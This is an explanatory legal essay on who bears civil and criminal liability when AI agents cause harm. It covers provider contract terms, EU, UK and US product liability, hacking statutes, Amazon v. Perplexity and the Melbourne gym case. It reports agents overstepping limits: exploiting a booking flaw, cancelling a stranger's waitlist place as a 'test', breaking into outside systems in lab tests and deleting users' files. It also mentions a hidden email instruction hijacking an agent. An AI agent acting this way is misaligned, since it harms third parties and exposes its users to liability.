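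OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from "a business or organization", so a sole trader may owe one when using a Dot to chase invoices, but would not when using it to book a holiday.

Outside Europe, OpenAI's terms require arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, for most disputes. Users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account. Circle also gives users 30 days to opt out. Its terms set the hearing in New York unless both sides agree otherwise, and require users to bring claims within a year. Both companies ban class actions, which matters most when a fault costs thousands of people $30 each, too little for any of them to sue alone. For the espresso machine, small-claims court is the more realistic choice, and both contracts allow it.

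OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* give European users a very different contract. The company promises reasonable skill and care, and consumers can sue in their local courts under their own country's law. The terms don't cap what private users can recover or require them to indemnify OpenAI. OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses that result from its breach of the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. Its warnings about mistakes would help the user here because they show that OpenAI foresaw those mistakes, even though a neighbour could use the same warnings as evidence that the user was careless. The $100-or-12-months cap still applies to "commercial or business use", so a European sole trader may be no better off than an American one.

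Companies sometimes offer recourse voluntarily. Meta says eligible Muse purchases carry protections from Link, including no-fee returns and a return guarantee, according to Relevant Audience's *Meta launches Muse, an AI agent that books, fills forms and buys*. An American whose agent bought the wrong espresso machine might get more from that guarantee than from a lawsuit, if the purchase is eligible.

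### Terms that courts may refuse to enforce

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit the consumer's rights when the supplier performs badly and those that force consumers into arbitration not covered by legal provisions.

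Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, applied this test to six AI services, including ChatGPT and Claude, using the terms in force on 6 November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for what the AI produced, and none gave guidance on how to meet that responsibility. A user can only reword her request, while the provider controls the model, the filters and the hidden instructions sent with it. On that basis, Pandit and colleagues consider the terms potentially unfair and want consumer authorities to investigate. They are more certain that DeepSeek's clause applying only Chinese law is unfair, because it would make European consumers bring their claims in China.

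Their study concerns text and images, and users have more control over an agent's actions, since they can withhold access, set limits and insist on approving each step. A court could reasonably hold a user to a clause that makes her responsible for a purchase she approved on screen. The same clause is much harder to defend if the agent broke a €300 limit she set in the provider's app, because only the provider could enforce that limit.

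EU law also gives her rights that no contract can remove. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, an agent must do what the contract describes and what consumers can reasonably expect of such software. If it doesn't, the provider must fix it, and if the provider fails to, the user can reduce the price or end the contract. These remedies return some of her subscription fee, but national law determines whether she can recover damages for the espresso machine.

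The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses a similar fairness test and adds some fixed rules. A company that supplies a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and it cannot exclude that duty or cap its liability below the price the consumer paid. A cap of six months' fees could therefore fail against someone who had paid for a year, and a higher cap would still have to be fair. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, a clause that forces a consumer to arbitrate a claim of £5,000 or less is automatically unfair. The Australian Consumer Law also guarantees consumers due care and skill, and a contract cannot exclude that guarantee.

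American law offers much less. Courts can strike down a term as unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided and imposed without real choice, but they rarely do. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides a California rule against class-action waivers in many consumer contracts. States therefore have little power to ban the waivers in OpenAI's and Circle's terms.

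California's Civil Code bars a company from using a contract to escape responsibility for fraud or deliberate injury, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that this also invalidates caps on damages for deliberate wrongs. An agent's misreading of a bundle offer is at most evidence of carelessness by the company, so an American user who has only lost money should expect the cap to hold.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

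Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. The 1985 directive, which still governs older products, left unclear whether software on its own was a product. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability under the new directive.

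The start date may matter for Dots, which OpenAI opened to Europe a week earlier, on 2 December. A user harmed next year might have to argue that a later update changed the agent enough for it to count as a new product.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses only for work
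- the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes

The directive adds lost data to the list and drops the old rule excluding property damage below €500. If a Dot erased a user's private archive, she could claim the cost of hiring a specialist to recover it. She would get little if she had a backup, since she could restore the files for free. If the files were family photographs that no one could recover, most of her loss would be sentimental, and whether she could claim for that would depend on national law.

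The neighbour whose business records the agent deleted could not claim under the directive, because he used the data for work. The espresso buyer could not claim either, because she lost only money. The directive therefore does not cover two of the most likely kinds of loss.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider how people can foreseeably use it, how it interacts with other products, whether it keeps learning after sale, and which cybersecurity requirements apply. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. They also state that a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe, so OpenAI and Meta could not escape liability just by telling users that agents make mistakes.

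The manufacturer also stays responsible for updates it controls, and for failing to supply security updates the product needs. If an attacker hijacks an agent through a security flaw that counts as a defect, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker.

The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, the court can presume the defect unless the company disproves it. This would help a user who has the agent's log but can't see why the model deleted her files.

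In the EU, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially legally becomes its manufacturer. They can escape liability by showing that the defect is in a part the modification did not affect. Chris Boyd changed OpenClaw's code after it sent hundreds of unwanted messages. Changing his own copy for private use would not have made him a manufacturer there, but a sole trader who sold a rewritten version to other shops could become one.

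The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. For private users, the presumption would have applied only if they had materially interfered with how the system ran, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and later did so. Claims against careless users and providers in the EU therefore still depend on each country's rules of proof.

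Britain has not adopted the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the 1985 version and leaves the same doubt about software. Australia is clearer because its Consumer Law defines goods to include computer software.

### Software as a product in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges disagree about whether it covers software. In the best-known AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it intensively, died by suicide in 2024.

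In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in the chatbot's messages. She also let Garcia proceed with a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

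Judge Conway's distinction would probably help a user whose agent deleted her files, because a deletion is something the software does, unlike a chatbot's words, which may be expression. The ruling on Google could also help a user whose provider built its agent on another company's model, because it suggests she could sue the model developer too.

Other judges have taken different views. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2023, a Los Angeles judge rejected product liability claims against social media companies but let negligence claims continue. A few weeks later, a federal judge handling similar lawsuits examined the apps feature by feature and allowed claims about features such as parental controls.

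Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on a product liability theory, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The article summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects plaintiffs to allege defective design, missing safeguards and inadequate warnings. The firm also expects reasonable care to require more as industry standards develop, so a provider could later be negligent for omitting a safeguard that is optional today.

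Even a clear ruling that AI agents are products would not help the espresso buyer, because strict product liability in most states covers injury and damage to other property but not purely financial loss. She would still have to claim under the contract, where the cap applies.

### A careless user and a defective product

A provider will often reply that the user was careless too. Suppose a defect in an agent destroys $2,000 worth of the user's property, and a court puts 60% of the blame on her because she ignored two warnings. She would recover $800 in California but nothing in Texas, where the law bars claimants who bear more than half the responsibility. Under the new EU directive, a court can reduce or refuse her compensation. Juries already divide blame between users and the companies behind the software. One in Florida put a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash on Tesla.

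The calculation changes when someone else suffers the loss. Suppose the neighbour proves that the user and OpenAI both carelessly caused his $2,000 loss, and the court again assigns her 60% of the fault. In Florida, each would generally pay only their own share, so she would owe $1,200. In California, the neighbour could collect the full $2,000 from either of them. If he collected it from her, she could seek OpenAI's $800 share, but OpenAI would argue that its contract with her limits the claim to $240. If that argument succeeded, she would bear $1,760 of the loss instead of $1,200.

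She would be better off if the neighbour also sued OpenAI, since its liability cap does not bind him. If he sued Anthropic, however, it could claim against her under the indemnity. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a defendant who has paid recover a fair share from anyone else liable for the same damage, but she would have to show that the provider was liable to the neighbour.

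### Whether the model developer should pay first

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks that frontier AI labs are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share of it when their own choices contribute to the harm. Lior also doubts that a claim has to fail because the model is opaque. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that without examining the software.

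Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding the model. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

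Lior is mainly arguing about who ought to pay, while Calo is predicting what judges will do, so both could be right. Lior's argument is stronger when the model causes the harm, such as through a tendency to exploit security flaws to finish an errand, because the developer can test for that tendency and the user can't. It is weaker when the user connected the agent to a stranger's records and switched off approvals, because the developer may not know about either choice.

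Calo's prediction matters more to a user deciding whether to sue now. If her claim depends on negligence, she needs evidence of what the company knew and how it tested the model, and expert witnesses could cost far more than she lost. For a loss of $2,000, a right to sue for negligence is worth little unless a regulator or a group of claimants has already gathered that evidence.

### When there may be no one to sue

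Lior's approach also assumes that an identifiable company is behind the agent. Axios points out that open-source models make it harder to decide who should pay. A private person who runs OpenClaw at home may find that everyone they could sue has a good defense.

The programmers who wrote the open-source agent gave it away under a licence that disclaims warranties and liability. The new Product Liability Directive exempts free, open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity, because legislators did not want to discourage volunteers. The Digital Content Directive has a similar exemption. A company that builds such software into a product it sells takes on liability for it, but someone who downloads the code directly has bought nothing from such a company.

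The user may have a contract with the model developer. If he connects OpenClaw to Claude with an API key (a code that gives software access to the model), Anthropic applies its commercial, not consumer, terms. In the EU and the UK, he may still count as a consumer if he uses the agent for private purposes, even if the contract is labelled commercial. But Anthropic could argue that its model only returned text, and that OpenClaw turned the text into actions on a computer whose permissions he had set. He would have to show that the defect was in the model and not in OpenClaw or his own settings.

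If he downloads a free model and runs it on his own computer, he may not even have that contract. A company that releases a free model as part of its business might still be acting commercially under the directive, but a user in Lyon could find it hard to sue a developer with no European office or importer. If a hidden instruction in an email then made his agent wipe his private files, the sender would clearly be liable, but he would have to find them first.

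## Criminal intent and unauthorised access

If a user's AI agent breaks into someone else's computer system and a court treats the break-in as her crime, she pays the fine or serves the sentence herself, whereas she may be able to pass a financial loss on to the provider. But prosecutors have to prove much more than a civil claimant does, and most of it concerns her state of mind.

Most crimes combine a conduct element, such as entering a computer system without permission, with mens rea, the state of mind the offence requires. Delegation doesn't remove the conduct element. Someone who sends a small child to take a purse is guilty of theft, and US federal law treats anyone who "willfully causes" a criminal act as if they had done it personally. A user who orders a crime is likewise responsible when software carries it out.

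A user who did not tell her agent to access a system without authorisation is in a much better position. Criminal liability generally depends on her own state of mind, even though a court can hold her to a contract for an order she never saw. If the agent's log shows that it concluded a site's rules forbid a booking, the log is evidence of what she knew only if she read it.

### What the user meant, knew or suspected

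Intention is the easiest state of mind to recognise. A user who gives her agent her ex-husband's password and tells it to read his email intends to access his account, even though the agent carries out the act.

Knowledge means being aware that something is true. Suppose an agent shows its user a plan to download a customer list with a login that her former employer forgot to cancel. If she reads the plan before approving it, she knows that she has no permission, but if she approves it unread, she is careless and lacks that knowledge.

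Recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and taking it without good reason. If a user has watched her agent get into a closed ticket sale by guessing other buyers' order numbers, and the following week tells it to get tickets "whatever it takes", she is reckless about a second break-in. A user who never thought of the risk is not reckless under English or Australian federal law, however obvious it was. But AI laboratories disclosed in July 2026 that agents had broken into outside systems during tests, so fewer users will be believed when they say the risk never occurred to them.

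Wilful blindness allows prosecutors to prove knowledge against someone who deliberately avoided it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believed a fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A user meets both conditions if she strongly suspects that her agent is using stolen discount codes and turns off its activity log so that she won't find out. If she turned off the log to save storage space, she would not meet the second condition. Australian law is stricter with prosecutors. In *Pereira v DPP* (1988), the High Court held that where an offence requires actual knowledge, they must prove it, although a jury may infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask.

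An agent can act weeks after its last instruction, so its user may learn of a break-in only afterwards. Learning about it then does not make the user guilty of it, but letting it continue might. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter in Birmingham fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room without putting it out. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then done nothing about it. An English prosecutor could make the same argument against a user who discovers her agent inside a stranger's account and leaves it running.

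### Offences that need no guilty mind

For strict-liability offences, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove mens rea for at least one part of the crime, so "my agent chose it" is no defence. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), the English Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who possessed an electrical stun device, a prohibited weapon, although they said they thought it was a torch. A user could commit the same offence if she asks her agent to buy a powerful torch from an overseas shop, the agent picks a model with a built-in stun device, and she keeps it at home. A judge could take her ignorance into account when sentencing her, but it would not prevent a conviction.

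Sole traders face more offences that require no criminal intent, because many of those offences regulate selling. In *Harrow London Borough Council v Shah* (1999), a shop assistant sold a lottery ticket to a 13-year-old. The High Court held that the shop's owners could be guilty even though they had told their staff to check ages. A trader whose agent runs her online shop could be in the same position. Many newer statutes, including the British rules on selling knives to children, give a defence to traders who took all reasonable precautions. Under those statutes, the limits she set on the agent would count in her favour.

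Australia's federal Criminal Code allows a defence of reasonable mistake to strict-liability offences, but only if the defendant considered the facts and got them wrong. Someone who left a purchase entirely to an AI agent may never have considered them.

Hacking offences in American, British and Australian law all require some intention or knowledge about the access itself. With AI agents, the difficulty has been deciding who accessed the system.

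### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI startup, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

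Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in the line of text that browsers send to websites, which would have let Amazon block it. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and putting customers' data at risk, and it sued a few days later.

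Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, obtained information, and thereby caused at least $5,000 in loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. She called the question close. She relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that once Facebook had told a company to stay away, the company needed permission from Facebook as well as from Facebook's users. On that reasoning, a customer's consent could not replace Amazon's.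 The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On 4 August Judges Milan Smith, Eric Tung and John Hinderaker set the injunction aside. They held that Amazon was unlikely to win because Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges took access to mean "entering a computer system itself".

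Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the court decided who had accessed Amazon's computers. The court first found that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. It then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as its own tool to gain access, and decided that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the Assistant's help. Sending instructions to the Assistant did not by itself amount to access by Perplexity. The Assistant could not be the one gaining access either, because the statute punishes "whoever" does so and the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, not a person.

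The judges drew on a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF reports that they said the brief described the system "most clearly". Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple is making the purchase.

*Power Ventures* was an obstacle because it was the court's own precedent. The judges pointed out that the earlier panel had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on authorisation. Power's systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook directly.

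The court supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies in civil CFAA cases, because the same wording defines the crime. The judges added that Amazon's interpretation "could expose users themselves to criminal liability", as conspirators or accomplices in Perplexity's alleged unauthorised access. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

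The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. They were judging Amazon's chances on an early record, so the case continues. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users".

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

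Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's Muse. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), both moves rely on contract law, not hacking law. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a pop-up saying that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

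### Whether the ruling exposes users

The judges worried that users could be treated as accomplices. If Perplexity had illegally accessed Amazon's computers, a customer who asked it to shop there might have aided the crime. The court found that Perplexity had not accessed the computers, so there was no crime by Perplexity for the customer to aid. But the finding also means that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers.

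A prosecutor could try to build a case against a customer who sent the Assistant to Amazon. She sent it there on purpose, so the access was intentional. She also obtained information, because reading a product page is enough. The $5,000 minimum applies to civil claims and some of the more serious crimes, but not to the basic offence, which carries up to a year in prison. The prosecutor would still have to show that the access was unauthorised. Amazon's conditions prohibit unauthorised agents, and anyone who has clicked past the pop-up knows that Amazon objects.

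Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks what legal position Perplexity's users are in if the company is not liable, and whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against them. He also worries that people would face serious legal risk if they had to check whether they were allowed to visit each website.

A user accused of unauthorised access can best reply that she entered her own account with her own password. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain that information, even though his department's policy forbade doing so for that purpose. The court warned that a broader reading of the statute would criminalise "a breathtaking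 amount of commonplace computer activity". *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents. Amazon objects to the software the customer uses, but she still has the right to enter her account.

*Power Ventures*, although Amazon relied on it, also helps her. The court held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. In California she could also cite *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), as Wu does. The Ninth Circuit held in that case that someone who is allowed to take data does not break the state's hacking law by using a method that the terms prohibit.

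A 2022 Justice Department policy told prosecutors not to bring charges based only on a breach of a website's terms, and to charge unauthorised access only if the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised. The policy gives defendants no rights in court, and the department can change it.

In *Van Buren*, however, the Supreme Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and policies can count too. Amazon could argue that a technical block on the Assistant is a gate, and that a user who gets round it has no authorisation. Wu answers that a block aimed at the software leaves the customer's own login valid, so it is only a contract term in the form of code. That is persuasive when the shopper's account is in good standing.

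That argument is much less persuasive if Amazon has closed her account and told her in writing to stay away. If she then has her agent open a new account under another name, she looks a lot like the company in *Power Ventures*. It is less clear whether she may use her husband's account. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, favours an agency test for shared passwords, under which a borrower has the account holder's permission only while acting on the account holder's behalf. On that view, she may use his account to order coffee for him, but not to get round her own ban.

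For ordinary shopping, the risk of a hacking conviction is remote, and contract law is a more likely source of trouble. Ropes & Gray point to the data company hiQ, which won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn but later accepted a $500,000 judgment after the trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon would struggle to prove losses close to that amount against one shopper, but it can close her account. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed anyone's account for using the Assistant.

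Agents that run on the provider's own computers may change the analysis. Wu notes that the industry is moving this way, citing OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on a virtual computer. If such an agent contacts Amazon from OpenAI's servers, a court could decide that OpenAI is the one gaining access. That decision would bring back the danger that worried the Ninth Circuit, that the user could be an accomplice, even though it might seem to help her.

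Wu would avoid this by asking whom the agent was acting for. A provider whose agent is doing what the user asked would be presumed to have the user's permission to enter, but would lose it by using the session for its own purposes. No court has adopted this test, though it is fairer to users than a rule that depends on a server's location, which they cannot know.

### Damage the user did not intend

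Other parts of the CFAA deal with damage, which includes any impairment of data, such as deleting it, and each requires a different mental element. Under section 1030(a)(5)(A), the defendant must cause the damage intentionally. Under (B), it is enough to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly damage it. Under (C), a person who intentionally gains such access is guilty if it causes damage and loss, even if they could not have expected either.

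This approach comes from *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread between computers through security holes. He wanted to show how weak the security was and designed the program not to slow the machines down. To avoid infecting the same machine repeatedly, the program checked each computer for an existing copy. Because administrators could block it by faking a copy's presence, Morris made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and computers crashed at universities and military sites around the country. Repairs cost between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

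Morris argued that he had never meant to cause damage. The federal appeals court in New York held that the statute, as it then stood, required proof that he intended the access but not the harm. It also rejected his argument that he had permission to use some of the computers, because his program had used features such as the email system in ways unrelated to their intended function. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

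The rule in *Morris* doesn't apply to someone who asks an AI agent to book a class, even if the agent does more than she planned, as Morris's program did. An agent that exploits a missing permission check in the booking system is arguably not using the system for its intended function, but the user didn't intend it to enter a computer without permission, whereas Morris wrote his program to do so.

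The computer damage provisions in 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5) would apply to a self-employed trainer who gives his agent a leaked password for a rival studio's booking system and tells it to look at the prices. If the agent also deletes a week of bookings, costing the studio $6,000, he is probably guilty under (C), even though he only wanted to look. If he knew the agent might delete things, he is guilty under (B) and could go to prison for up to five years because the loss exceeds $5,000.

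If an agent enters through an account that its user is entitled to use, neither (B) nor (C) applies, because they do not cover people who merely exceed their authorised access. If an agent tidying a shared folder deletes a neighbour's records, a prosecutor charging the user with causing damage would have to prove that she intended the damage. Carelessness alone would not make her criminally liable, though she may still owe the neighbour money.

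### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is mostly about cyber defence and early government access to powerful models. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA, federal identity fraud and wire fraud laws, and other criminal statutes against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer without permission. One example it gives is "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

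The word "anyone" in the U.S. executive order on AI includes private users. But the order creates no new offence, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* points out, and a president can't remove the intent requirements from an act of Congress. The order also applies only to access that is already illegal.

In practice, the order affects which cases prosecutors choose. Before June, a federal prosecutor might have left the trainer's $6,000 break-in to the civil courts, but the use of an agent is now a reason to prosecute it. The order gives no such reason to prosecute someone whose agent compared prices through her own account.

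### Hacking offences in Britain and Australia

The British and Australian offences depend more on knowledge. The table lists the main provisions and the maximum prison term for a first offence.

| Offence | State of mind about the entry or change | State of mind about harm | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, CFAA (a)(2) | Intentional access | None required | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
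| US, CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access | Recklessness | 1 year, or 5 for serious harm |
| US, CFAA (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access | None required | 1 year |
| UK, Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intends access and knows that it is unauthorised | None required | 2 years |
| UK, Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Knows that the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness | 10 years |
| Australia, Criminal Code, section 478.1 | Intends the access or change and knows that it is unauthorised | None required | 2 years |
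| Australia, Criminal Code, section 477.2 | Knows that the change is unauthorised | Recklessness | 10 years |

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who causes a computer to perform "any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Instructing an agent causes a computer to perform a function, so delegating the task does not prevent prosecution. The intent need not concern any particular data or computer. A user who tells her agent to find and copy some company's unprotected customer list can be guilty even if she does not know which company it will choose.

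Good motives don't excuse unauthorised access. In 2005 a London magistrates' court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, and fined him £400. He had donated to a tsunami appeal online, worried that the site was fake, and tested it by typing an address meant to reach files outside the public pages. A British user who asks an agent to check whether it can get into a system should expect the same treatment.

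Britain has no equivalent of *Van Buren*, so a shopper's position is less certain there. Her access is unauthorised if she lacks consent to "access of the kind in question" from whoever controls it. A prosecutor could say that Amazon consents to access by customers but not by their agents, and that it notified her of this in the pop-up. Her lawyer could cite *R v Bow Street Magistrates, ex parte Allison* (1999), in which an American Express employee had opened customer accounts that her job did not require her to see. The House of Lords held that permission must cover both the particular data and the kind of access. The Act's definition of access includes copying, altering and using data, and doesn't distinguish between doing so by hand and with software. A customer who has consent to view and order through her own account therefore probably needs no further consent to use an agent.

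Australia's Criminal Code deals with delegation expressly. Under section 476.2, a person causes unauthorised access to data, or an unauthorised change to it, if their conduct "substantially contributes to it". Section 478.1 covers only restricted data, meaning data protected by an access control system. Section 477.2 has no such limit, but the change must threaten access to data or its reliability, security or operation. Victoria has similar offences.

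### Andrew Bird's two requests

Bird, the user in the Melbourne gym case, first asked his agent to book him into popular classes, and it bypassed the gym's booking window to book them early. A prosecutor could show that his request substantially contributed to the early bookings, since the agent would have done nothing without it. The bookings may also have been unauthorised changes to the gym's data.

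The case would then fail, because at that point Bird intended only the kind of booking that any member can make. He did not know that the agent would find and use a flaw in the software. Choosing an experimental agent like OpenClaw may have been careless, but carelessness is not enough for an offence under section 478.1 or section 477.2. Finding out later what the agent had done could not make up for his not knowing at the time.

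Before the user mentioned the waitlist, the agent had told him that it could bypass the gym's limits, so he could no longer say that the possibility had never occurred to him. A gym member also knows that he has no right to rearrange a waitlist.

Under section 478.1, Bird's exact words would matter a great deal. If he told the agent to move him up, as some reports say, a prosecutor could argue that he intended a change to the list and knew he wasn't entitled to make it. The prosecutor would not have to prove he wanted the agent to remove anyone in particular. Bird could answer that he expected the agent to use legitimate means, such as asking the gym.

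If he only asked whether it was possible, which is more likely, the case is much weaker because he did not instruct the agent to act. The agent found out by cancelling a stranger's place, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Bird knew it would experiment on the live list. He may have been aware of a risk that it would break the rules again, but section 478.1 requires that he intended the change.

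The prosecutor would also have to show that the waitlist was restricted data. It probably was, because the system as a whole controlled access to the list despite the missing permission check. Bird's lawyer could argue that the missing check left cancellations unrestricted, but on that reading the law would protect only systems that nobody can break into.

Section 477.2 avoids that argument, and it suits the cancellation better because removing a member makes the waitlist unreliable. Recklessness about that effect is enough, but the prosecution must also prove that Bird knew the change was unauthorised. Under *Pereira*, a strong suspicion would not be enough. Knowledge would be hard to prove, because Bird learned of the cancellation only when the agent reported it as a test.

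The user would have been at real risk of criminal liability if he had then told the agent to remove the two people still ahead of him, because he would have intended the changes, known that he had no right to make them, and known exactly how the agent would make them. Instead, he told it to put back the person it had already removed and to report the flaw. That could not undo any offence he had already committed, but it is good evidence that he never intended the removal.

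No published account of the case reports a charge against Bird or a statement by the police.

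## The duty to supervise: drivers who relied on driver assistance

Many agents ask the user before they take a risky step. If the user approves a step that harms someone, that person will argue that the user could have stopped it and didn't. No court appears to have decided such a claim about an AI agent, but several have dealt with drivers who let a car steer itself and failed to intervene.

Engineers divide driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car can steer and control its speed, but a human must watch the road throughout, take over when necessary, and is still legally the driver. At higher levels the system does the driving under set conditions, and some countries then relieve the human of part of the responsibility. Germany's Road Traffic Act, for example, allows someone who switches on a highly automated driving function to turn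 their attention away from the traffic, but they are still the driver and must stay alert enough to take over.

A driver can break this duty without causing an accident. In 2018 an English court banned Bhavesh Patel from driving for 18 months after he admitted dangerous driving. A witness had filmed him in the passenger seat of his Tesla on the M1 motorway, with Autopilot on and nobody at the wheel.

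### Rafaela Vasquez and the Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Prosecutors said she was streaming a television show on her phone, according to FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was looking at Uber's staff messages on a work phone.

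Prosecutors first charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, ABC15 reports. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, a more culpable state of mind than negligent homicide requires, but it doesn't require a death. Vasquez therefore admitted to knowingly ignoring a serious risk in exchange for a lighter sentence.

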